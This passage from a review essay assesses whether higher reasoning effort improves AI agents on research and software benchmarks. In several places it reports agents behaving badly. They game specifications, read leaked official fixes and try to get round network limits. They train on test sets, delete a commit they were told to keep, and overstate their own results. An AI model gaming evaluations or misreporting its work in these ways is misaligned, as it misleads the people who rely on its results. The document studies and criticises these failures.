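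The rules of the test suited models that think for a long time. An attempt ended after 100 messages or 120 minutes of running tools, and neither limit counted time spent thinking. The tool for submitting work also returned an error until an agent had sent 25 messages or used 30 minutes of tool time, so early stopping, which had greatly lowered o1's score on PaperBench, was less of a problem. But this early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The evaluators adjusted their prompts and added ways to recover from errors, but a version with better tool use might have scored higher.

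The British institute's machine learning results are based on even less evidence. o1 and the newer Sonnet both scored 2%, averaged over two families of tasks. In the first, the agent had to fix bugs in a training run, and each model succeeded once in 20 attempts. In the second, it had to write an efficient program to remove duplicates from a dataset, and neither model succeeded in ten attempts. One more debugging success would have doubled either model's score.

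### Making training faster

Making a training run faster is a research engineering task whose success can be measured precisely. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR (2026) counted four official records between late 2025 and early 2026 that were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. All four agents were specialised systems built by research teams, so the records reflect the scaffold and the human partner as well as the model.

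In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed comparing agents with people on such problems by their expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. Above that amount, the human replaces the agent as the cheaper choice. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* describes the first results. Six models started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for the model and computing time.

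GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but METR found that their gains were random variation between training runs. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR estimates that human work costs about $2,500 per 1% of speedup, though it considers this figure very uncertain. At that rate, matching Opus 4.8's gain would cost about $3,750.

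The newer models were clearly better at this task, but GPT-5 was already a reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning caused the difference. Volunteers had already found the large improvements by March 2026, so an agent starting from that point might gain very little even if it had useful skills.

A smaller speedrun is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. A post on the forum LessWrong, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, compares Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, with five runs each and up to 100 million tokens per run. All three first started from the best known solution, which takes 1.98 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it, so the evaluators gave them an easier starting point of 2.59 seconds. Their percentage improvements are therefore not comparable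 with Fable 5's.

As its title indicates, the post reports that Fable 5 achieved the best result and also engaged in specification gaming, or reward hacking. The two findings are hard to separate in a speedrun because an agent can reduce its time either by improving the training method or by exploiting a gap in the rules. Evaluators have to inspect the code before counting a faster time as progress in research engineering.

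### Research tasks in late 2026

Laboratories now also estimate how often agents complete their researchers' everyday work. OpenAI's update *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers tasks that its staff gave to coding agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

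The success rate depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. An agent monitoring a training run can often succeed by noticing a problem, but infrastructure code has to work with everything around it.

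These differences make the overall trend hard to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. For example, if half of the tasks involved monitoring and half involved writing serving code, agents would succeed in 52% overall at the reported rates. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the figure would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents.

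The models and the amount of computation changed as well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, during the period it measured. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at OpenAI's customer prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by October, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Longer reasoning may account for some of that increase, but researchers were also running more agents at once. OpenAI's figures don't compare the same model on the same tasks with more and less reasoning, so they can't show how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from longer reasoning.

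Naam also uses the internal figures to question benchmark trends. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's time horizons greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. He points out that the length of tasks agents could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations implied. A lower level of success is unsurprising, because real tasks are less tidy than automatically scored ones. The slower growth is stronger evidence for his argument, but it covers only four months, and a change in the mix of delegated tasks could distort it in either direction.

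Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave agents a harder problem in autumn 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper it has never seen. The technique in that paper was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had to match its improvement in performance but could use a different method.

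The best attempts achieved 15% of that improvement after using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments. The models had not seen the paper, so they could not recall its solution, as they might with an old Kaggle competition. However, the result covers only one target method, and agents might come closer to matching another. The 15% is also the best result among several frontier models, so it does not measure the effect of additional reasoning on a single model.

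## Raising the effort setting on one model

Most of the comparisons so far changed the model, the scaffold or both. Running one model at two effort settings keeps its weights fixed, so it better isolates the effect of longer reasoning, although a higher setting can also change how many actions an agent takes and how it uses them.

Comparisons of effort settings on machine learning research tasks are small and show little clear gain from higher effort. On software tasks, where the evidence is better, higher effort usually raises the average score by several points but can cost several times as much.

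### Effort on machine learning research tasks

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers nine benchmarks, including the 45 hardest tasks of CORE-Bench. It tested o4-mini at low and high effort, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning off and at "high", which meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract overstates this result by reporting that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, since the 21 include ties.

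Most of these results come from single runs, because repeating them would have cost too much. Suppose an agent has the same chance $p$ of solving each of $n$ tasks at both settings. The gap between two single runs then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an agent that solves a third of the 45 CORE-Bench tasks, the standard error of the difference between two runs is about 10 percentage points. Differences in task difficulty make it somewhat smaller, but a comparison of this size could still miss a useful gain or a real loss. The overall count of 15 improvements in 36 comparisons is also weak evidence that raising effort hurts performance. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, a count of 15 or fewer would occur about one time in five.

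The effort setting made little difference in Nadgir and colleagues' later tests on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, where GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI already solved nearly every task at medium effort.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied effort more systematically in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*. They tested two coding agents, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, using records of a game in which players on a network share letters to form words. One task was to build a model that predicts each player's next action, and the other was to build a simulator of whole games. Each task had two measures of quality, and the prompt specified which one to optimise.

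He et al. ran GPT-5.5 at low, medium and xhigh effort, and Opus 4.7 at medium, high and max. They also varied which games they held back for testing and how much training data the agent saw. They ran each of the 144 combinations once, and 140 runs produced valid results.

Effort had only a weak effect on the measure the agent was optimising. The p-values for the four measures were 0.075, 0.108, 0.926 and 0.029, and none met the threshold of 0.0125, which corrects for testing four measures. However, the estimated trend was upward on all four, and with at most 36 runs per measure, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

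The effect on resource use was much clearer. From the lowest to the highest setting, median token use, excluding cached text, rose from 69,600 to 170,500 for GPT-5.5 and from 29,400 to 91,600 for Opus 4.7. The median submitted script grew from 127 lines for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Opus 4.7 to about 260 for both. Opus 4.7 runs that used more tokens scored slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.28), but GPT-5.5 runs that used more tokens did not (0.01).

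He and colleagues also combined quality and cost into one number,

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(y_1 + y_2 - c - t\right)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores on the assigned measure and the other one, and $c$ and $t$ are the logarithms of dollar cost and running time. All four are in standard deviations. Higher effort lowered $U$ for both agents on all four measures, significantly so in seven of the eight cases. This does not mean that the agents built worse models. The formula gives cost and time as much weight as quality, and effort changed cost far more than quality. A researcher who would gladly pay a few more dollars for a slightly better model would choose different weights and might reach the opposite conclusion.

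Higher effort could help more on larger projects, but these are expensive to repeat. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has ten hours and one H100 graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The best agent in March 2026 scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the instruction-tuned versions released by the models' developers.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) combines seven benchmarks with four base models in its full test, so one pass can take 280 GPU-hours. Testing three effort levels three times each could take 2,520 GPU-hours. Its agents include GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Those two differ in both model and tool, so a gap between their results would be weak evidence about the effect of effort.

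### Eight models on software and terminal tasks

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published a much broader comparison of effort levels across eight models. Its agent tasks are software and terminal work, not machine learning research. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent completes on a command line. The study also used a sample of 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which the agent resolves a reported issue in an existing software project.

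For each model, the tasks, prompts and scaffold stayed the same at every effort level. Each agent task ran once per level. The table compares each model's lowest reasoning setting with the highest one tested. The corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro prevents agents from finding the official solution, which was accessible in the original.

| Model | Settings | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, original | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
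|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low, xhigh | 49.4%, 70.8% | 38.6%, 84.1% | 47.7%, 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low, xhigh | 65.2%, 74.2% | 56.8%, 72.7% | 50.0%, 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low, xhigh | 76.4%, 82.0% | 61.4%, 77.3% | 59.1%, 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low, xhigh | 57.3%, 75.3% | 54.5%, 79.5% | 56.8%, 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | high, max | 71.9%, 71.9% | 65.9%, 70.5% | 54.5%, 43.2% |
| Inkling | low, max | 31.5%, 37.1% | 18.2%, 65.9% | 25.0%, 54.5% |
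| Kimi K3 | low, max | 77.5%, 73.0% | 65.9%, 93.2% | 54.5%, 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low, max | 56.2%, 69.7% | 59.1%, 84.1% | 54.5%, 72.7% |
| Average change | | +9 points | +26 points | +8 points |

The 95% intervals around individual scores are roughly ±10 points on Terminal-Bench and ±14 on SWE-Bench Pro, so a single row is unreliable. The average over eight models is more reliable, and it is higher at higher effort even on the corrected tasks, although two models scored lower on those tasks at their top setting.

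Gains from higher effort were uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 Terminal-Bench tasks at both low and medium effort, 76 at high and 73 at xhigh. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 67 with reasoning off, 51 at low and 67 again at xhigh. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 35 with reasoning off and 63 at xhigh. Turning reasoning on and raising it further evidently have different effects, and both depend on the model.

### Whether higher effort makes agents worse

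At xhigh effort, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. Each of the eight models solved at least one task at its lowest setting that it failed at its highest. Sun and colleagues call these failures regressions but warn that chance can produce them because each task ran only once.

For example, if an agent solves a task 80% of the time at either setting, there is a 16% chance that it will succeed on the first run and fail on the second ($0.8 \times 0.2$), which would look like a loss. Forty such tasks would produce about six apparent losses and six apparent gains. The 13 tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol's result changed fit this pattern well. If each result was equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

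Sun and colleagues checked this with runs published by the makers of DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. The runs cover eight models, five of them at more than one effort setting, with four runs per task at each setting. A task counted as lost only if at least one run solved it at the lower setting and all four failed at the higher one. Each of the five models still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, gained 7 tasks and lost 12 from high to xhigh.

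Four runs reduce the role of chance without removing it. A task with a 25% success rate at both settings would still appear to be lost about 22% of the time:

$$\left(1 - 0.75^4\right) \times 0.75^4 \approx 0.22$$

Sun and colleagues conclude that the reversals occur about as often as expected by chance, so their results don't establish that longer reasoning made particular tasks harder. The results also show that someone who gets one run at a higher setting can fail a task that a lower setting would have solved.

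Other claims of harm rest on even smaller differences. In *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, Mühlbacher (2026) tested models on more than 150 web research tasks for FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools. GPT-5 fell from 49.6% at low effort to 48.1% at high, and Gemini 3 Flash from 49.9% to 47.9%. The post calls GPT-5's drop a 3-point penalty, but it is 1.5 points. The post doesn't report the number of runs or any measure of uncertainty. By the formula above, the standard error of the difference between two single runs of 150 pass-or-fail tasks could be nearly 6 points, although partial credit or repeated runs would reduce it.

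A follow-up, *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini* (Mühlbacher, 2026), found that more reasoning raised scores by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mühlbacher suggests that the models that did worse spent their extra reasoning second-guessing good findings and pursuing marginal sources. This is plausible for tasks where the hard part is finding information, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

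### What higher effort costs on easy tasks

There is much stronger evidence that higher effort costs more than that it harms accuracy. Sun and colleagues measured the extra cost only on tasks that a model solved at every setting. This excludes the tasks on which more effort could have raised the score, so the result shows the waste on easy tasks rather than the overall value of effort.

On such tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol made an average of 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. The cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and input tokens accounted for $0.43 of the $0.97 increase. On Terminal-Bench, the same change in effort multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3 for Claude Sonnet 5.

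Turning reasoning off can make a model more expensive to run. On tasks that it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off.

### Leaked fixes and extra checking

Part of the apparent benefit of higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from agents reading the official fix instead of solving the task themselves. The original benchmark left each project's version history on the agent's machine, which could include the fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

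In one task, the xhigh run wrote its own fix, then found the official one, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the copy was exact. With reasoning off, the same model solved the task without looking at the official fix, at about a fifth of the cost.

For the corrected version, Sun and colleagues removed the version history and restricted network access. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 77.3% to 59.1% at xhigh and from 61.4% to 59.1% at low, which eliminated its 16-point gain from higher effort. All eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower at their top setting than on the original benchmark. As the table shows, the average gain from effort shrank from 26 points to 8, so the leak probably accounted for about two thirds of the original gain.

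The remaining 8 points may slightly understate the benefit, because the benchmark counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure. The sample is also small, with 44 tasks and one run of each.

After the correction, GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh effort and 9.1% at low, but the network restrictions blocked the attempts. The same problem could affect effort comparisons in machine learning research. Most of the original code for the papers in PaperBench is online, and agents in *PostTrainBench* sometimes trained on the test set or downloaded a finished model instead of training one. Evaluators who raise effort on these benchmarks would need to inspect the runs before attributing a higher score to better research.

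Higher effort also led agents to check their own work more. Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the steps in a sample of runs. On corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked their work more at their highest setting, whether they passed the task at both settings or failed it at both. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both settings and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

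These comparisons cover only tasks whose outcome stayed the same, so they cannot show whether checking helps. In a task about cleaning up a software repository, GLM-5.2 checked more at max effort but failed because it rewrote the project's history and deleted a commit that the grader required it to keep. Its run at a lower setting passed.

### Raising effort only after a failure

A user can run each task at the lowest effort setting and retry at the highest only if the first attempt fails. Sun and colleagues call this naïve laddering. They estimated its results from the runs they had already recorded, using the benchmark's grader to decide whether the first attempt had failed.

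Laddering matched or beat the highest setting for every model and benchmark. The method guarantees this. If $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{top}}$ are the sets of tasks solved at each setting, the ladder solves

$$S_{\text{low}} \cup S_{\text{top}}$$

which can't be smaller than $S_{\text{top}}$. The cost is more informative. On Terminal-Bench, laddering solved 5.6 percentage points more tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol than xhigh alone and cost 17.4% less. But four of the eight models cost more with laddering, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, by 88%. On corrected SWE-Bench Pro, seven of the eight cost less, and the median saving was 15.5%.

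Some of the improvement comes from having a second attempt. To separate this from the effect of effort, Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs to compare three policies that each allow one retry after a failure. The table gives the success rate and average cost per task. For GLM-5.2, "low" means high effort and "xhigh" means max effort.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
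|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, laddering came within about 3 points of two xhigh attempts and cost 37% less. The table is also strong evidence that effort helps on difficult software tasks. The first and last columns compare results with the same number of attempts, averaged over four runs per task at each setting. Higher effort raised success by 20 points or more for four of the models and by 9 points for GLM-5.2. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more effort generally hurts agents.

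Laddering, which means starting at a low effort setting and raising it if the first attempt falls short, requires a reliable way to judge that attempt. Machine learning research often lacks one. On RE-Bench, a user could watch the running score and raise the effort when progress stops, but on MLE-bench the agent has to judge its own work.

The agents that He and colleagues tested estimated their own scores well on one task and poorly on the other. When predicting players' actions, they were overconfident in only one of 72 runs. When building simulators, Opus 4.7 was overconfident in 83% of its runs on one of the two measures, and GPT-5.5 in about half. Higher effort did not make these estimates more cautious. In the worst case, an agent at maximum effort reported that its simulator had passed an internal check, and a ladder that relied on the agent's own assessment would have accepted that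 result, but the evaluators' program rejected almost all of the games the simulator generated.

Models are also poor at choosing the right effort setting in advance. Sun and colleagues asked them to pick the lowest setting likely to solve each task, based on its description. Their choices were not consistently better than settings assigned at random.

### When higher effort should help

Raising effort can add only a little when a lower setting already solves nearly every problem. On the 2026 AIME mathematics contest, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 96.7% at low effort over ten attempts per problem, leaving at most 3.3 points to gain. It scored 55.3% with reasoning off, so most of the benefit of reasoning came at low effort.

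*OccuBench* (2026) tests models on professional tasks in a working environment simulated by a language model. GPT-5.2 improved from 54.7% with reasoning off to 82.2% at xhigh, but this gain comes from both turning reasoning on and raising the effort setting. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 3.6 points between low and max.

Raising the effort setting also helps little if an agent misunderstands what success requires. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents reports of software bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 61.5% of tasks at low effort and 65.8% at xhigh, with an uncertainty of about 7 points on each figure. Changing the instructions had a far larger effect. The rate was 36.5% with instructions to edit the code, and 88.5% with instructions to reproduce the bug first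 and permission to make no change.

Longer reasoning can be a disadvantage when time and output are limited. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, asked agents to build engineering software from written specifications. GLM-5.3 Flash sometimes reasoned until it reached the limit of 64,000 output tokens in a single turn, which could take half an hour. Four of its 13 runs ended at the three-hour time limit.

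Long runs at high effort may also fill the context window sooner, because they contain more calls and often more text per call. The agent can then lose track of its earlier work, as o1 may have done on PaperBench. Higher effort is therefore more likely to help in a scaffold that saves important findings.

Effort should also matter less where an agent can test its ideas quickly and accurately. The small dataset in He and colleagues' experiment allowed fairly quick tests, which may be one reason effort improved quality so little there.

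## Planning: does reasoning choose better approaches?

A reasoning model could raise a research score by choosing better approaches, even if it writes and repairs code no better than a conventional model. Microsoft's R&D-Agent, a scaffold for Kaggle-style problems, allows a fairly direct test because one model can propose ideas while another implements them. *R&D-Agent* (Yang, Yang et al., 2025) reports that using a reasoning model only to propose ideas raised the medal rate on MLE-bench from 18.6% to 29.3%.

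Results on open research questions are much less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days on each of two unpublished questions. The agents began with sensible hypotheses but dropped them after weak tests. The experts who had posed the questions rejected the agents' papers.

### Separate models for ideas and code

R&D-Agent works in cycles. A research agent looks at earlier results and proposes an idea, then a development agent writes the code, debugs it on a small sample of the data and runs it on the full dataset. Yang and colleagues gave the system 12 hours per competition on one V100 GPU. They tried three combinations of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and its conventional model GPT-4.1.

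| Model proposing ideas | Model writing code | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 18.6% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 | 29.3% |
| o3 | o3 | 25.3% |

With GPT-4.1 writing the code, using o3 instead of GPT-4.1 to generate ideas added about eight medals across the 75 competitions. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, because the medal rate for the o3 and GPT-4.1 pairing varied only between 29.3% and 30.6% over the three runs Yang and colleagues did for their main results. The pairing's three-medal lead over o3 alone is less certain. If it is real, it may be because GPT-4.1 writes code without reasoning first, which leaves time for more cycles.

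The experiment omits the fourth combination, with GPT-4.1 proposing ideas and o3 writing code, so we can't tell whether o3 helps more with ideas than with code. o3 and GPT-4.1 also differ in more than reasoning training, so better general knowledge could account for some of the gain. The research agent proposes a new idea in every cycle, after seeing earlier results, so the gain reflects the choice of every experiment, not just the first plan.

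The scaffold and the choice of models both affect the score, although Yang and colleagues attribute their gains to the scaffold's design rather than the models. Changing one model within the same design moved the score by more than 10 points. On the same hardware, the o3 and GPT-4.1 pairing won medals in 29.7% of competitions in R&D-Agent but only 18.2% in ML-Master. The pairing produced a valid submission 94.2% of the time in R&D-Agent and 98.2% in ML-Master, so R&D-Agent's advantage came from better solutions rather than code that worked more often.

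Newer systems also separate the roles. In *Pro² Agent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro acts as principal investigator and directs the agents that implement and review the work. In a single run, the system produced valid submissions for all 75 competitions and beat the median human team in 84.0% of them. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 had reached 45.3% a year earlier, but the models also improved over that year, so the difference can't be credited to the principal investigator.

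### More reasoning about each idea

R&D-Agent can also vary how carefully a single model develops its ideas. The research agent normally analyses the current solution and the data, identifies the most serious problem, and forms hypotheses about how to fix it. It then drafts several ideas and picks one to implement. In one reduced version, the agent proposed an idea in a single step. Another removed the scaffold's timetable, which in the first hour limits the agent to methods that need little compute and later permits more demanding ones, such as combining several models. GPT-5 filled both roles in every version.

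| Version | Cycles per competition | Cycles that improved the solution | Time to first medal | Medal rate, 40 competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 45.9 | 41.1% | 2.9 hours | 65.8% |
| Ideas in one step | 55.3 | 23.0% | 1.7 hours | 50.0% |
| No timetable | 48.4 | 39.4% | 1.7 hours | 50.0% |

The full system completed 17% fewer cycles than the version that proposed ideas in one step, but many more of them were useful:

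$$45.9 \times 0.411 \approx 18.9 \qquad\qquad 55.3 \times 0.230 \approx 12.7$$

With 17% fewer cycles, each one had to be about 20% more productive to make up the difference. The share of cycles that improved the solution was 79% higher, so the time spent choosing experiments was worthwhile, at least in this case. Generating ideas also cost less than implementing them. In the full benchmark runs, the research agent cost $6.99 per competition and the development agent $13.75.

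The experiment tests a more elaborate way of prompting a reasoning model, though, not the effect of reasoning training. Each reduced version was run only once. The 40 competitions were those where R&D-Agent, AIDE or ML-Master had already won a medal, and choosing them partly by R&D-Agent's own successes biases the comparison in favour of the full system. Removing the timetable hurt performance as much as simplifying the reasoning did, so a fixed rule in the scaffold can handle some of the planning otherwise left to the model.

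GPT-5 apparently needed little help identifying which methods exist. When Yang and colleagues gave R&D-Agent notebooks and forum discussions from 85 other Kaggle competitions, its medal rate fell from 35.1% to 32.0% on the full benchmark and from 68.2% to 54.6% on the 22 low-complexity competitions. Notes on suitable methods had raised the medal rate in AutoMLGen, but those notes were organised by type of data, whereas R&D-Agent retrieved the material that looked most similar to the task. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 had already learned the standard methods and that the extra text was a distraction.

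### First drafts

Better planning should be visible in first drafts. Later solutions build on these drafts, so R&D-Agent deliberately starts its parallel branches from different ideas.

The evidence that reasoning improves first drafts is weak. R&D-Agent took an average of 2.9 hours to win its first medal when it developed ideas more carefully, compared with 1.7 hours when it proposed them in one step. The early ideas weren't necessarily worse, though. If the averages cover only competitions that ended in a medal, the 2.9-hour average includes extra competitions in which the one-step version never won a medal, and those probably took longer.

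When reinforcement learning improved MLExpert's result on the bird-recording competition, all of the gain came after the first draft. In Osman's experiment, having a small reasoning model write a plan before its code produced only two more medals in 60 attempts. A plan also helps only if the agent carries it out, and some agents in PaperBench's preliminary experiments never carried out theirs.

### New methods or better settings

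*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether agents improve machine learning systems by inventing better methods or by tuning existing ones. It tested o1-preview and several conventional models on 13 tasks from areas including computer vision, language, reinforcement learning and game theory. The models usually beat the starting solutions by finding better hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. They did not come up with new algorithms or architectures.

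That finding covers o1-preview as well as the conventional models, so early reasoning training evidently did not lead models to invent new methods instead of tuning existing ones. But tuning may be the right plan when an agent has a working solution, a score to raise and limited time, so failing to invent a method on such a task is weak evidence that the agent plans badly.

The seven competition tasks in *MLRC-Bench* (2025) call for new research methods. The best agent, which ran an experimental Gemini model from December 2024 in the MLAB scaffold, closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. A language model also rated how innovative the agents' ideas were, but its ratings did not match how well the ideas performed. An evaluator who graded plans this way to compare reasoning models with conventional ones could therefore reward plans that merely sound original.

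### Six days on an open question

Kaggle competitions and MLGym tasks give an agent a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without one, in what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up or remember the answers. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

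Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions at extra-high effort in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with $3,000 of API credit for each question plus credit for GPUs. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by altering its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model such as TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate on new data. The personality paper received 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

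The initial planning went well. Both reviewers found their own early approaches similar to the agents' first hypotheses. The engineering also went well. The agents repaired their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only fault they could not fix was a bug in OpenClaw itself. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve.

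The agents did much worse at deciding what their results meant. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration covering three methods. It tested the first, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches to the alarm and rejected all of them within 14 hours, relying on small or artificial tests. With more than 100 hours left, it changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm was possible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, objected that a few failed attempts can't prove that something is impossible in general.

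Kirgis and colleagues had anticipated this problem because agents in earlier trial runs had also settled on an approach too quickly. They told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. They also supplied a reviewing agent, which never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds. The two research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they reran individual experiments. Neither started again with a new approach, although both could have passed the question to an agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. Both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

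### Whether more reasoning would have helped

The trial runs used Opus 4.8 on the same questions with reasoning turned off. Those agents skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and stopped after a few days. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that more reasoning improved the quality of the work. This is plausible, but they also revised the scaffold between the trial and main runs, and they judged the trial papers too poor to send to the outside reviewers. The most important failure was that agents settled too early, and this happened both without reasoning and at extra-high effort. Max effort was not a practical alternative because those runs often timed out.

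GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the alarm question in a different scaffold, OpenAI's Codex, at the "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents. Like Opus 4.8, it ran experiments that were too small and contributed no new method, though it did find a real dataset to test on, where Opus 4.8 had mostly used artificial ones. Both models also managed their budgets badly. Opus 4.8 stopped with money left over, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper.

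Two questions are a very small sample, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to other approaches. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and this view could have influenced how it read the logs. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into early beliefs.

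The set-up may also have contributed to the failures. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The agents also had to submit a paper, with no option to report that they had found nothing, which may have led the alarm agent to claim impossibility. No human attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had taken months. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that the agents fell short of a conference paper, but it does not show that a researcher with the same deadline would have done better.

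### Where planning and judgement come apart

In R&D-Agent, every idea soon receives a score on held-back data, and the scaffold abandons branches that do badly, so a poor idea from the model does little harm. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves whether a test was good enough to reject a hypothesis, and they repeatedly accepted tests that weren't. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from the same team, makes a similar distinction and predicts quick progress on problems where success is easy to verify, such as making AI systems more efficient. The essay's title overstates what two cases can show, although its text calls the findings tentative.

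A larger test gives some support to this division. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 75 requests from researchers' own projects, complete with unfinished files and earlier decisions that still applied. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, met every requirement on 66.2% of the tasks. Study design was among the three hardest of seven kinds of work for every model. Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev, where the paper already specifies what to build. The two scores aren't on the same scale, because Code-Dev gives partial credit, while ARE-bench gives no credit for a task with any unmet requirement.

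Lin and colleagues also measured how well agents respect the context of a project. Three models passed about 69% of tasks when graders checked only the requested work and general standards, but between 28% and 40% when the work also had to fit earlier decisions and existing files. Opus 4.8 showed a similar weakness in the shadow evaluations, where it acknowledged the rules on exploration early in the run but later ignored them. An agent that loses track of its instructions will struggle to follow even a good plan for several days.

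A reliable score would solve only part of the problem. In InnovationEval, agents could measure whether a training technique worked, but they still fell far short of the target improvement. They probably struggled to find a good technique, whereas Opus 4.8 had promising ideas in its first hours but discarded them without testing them properly.

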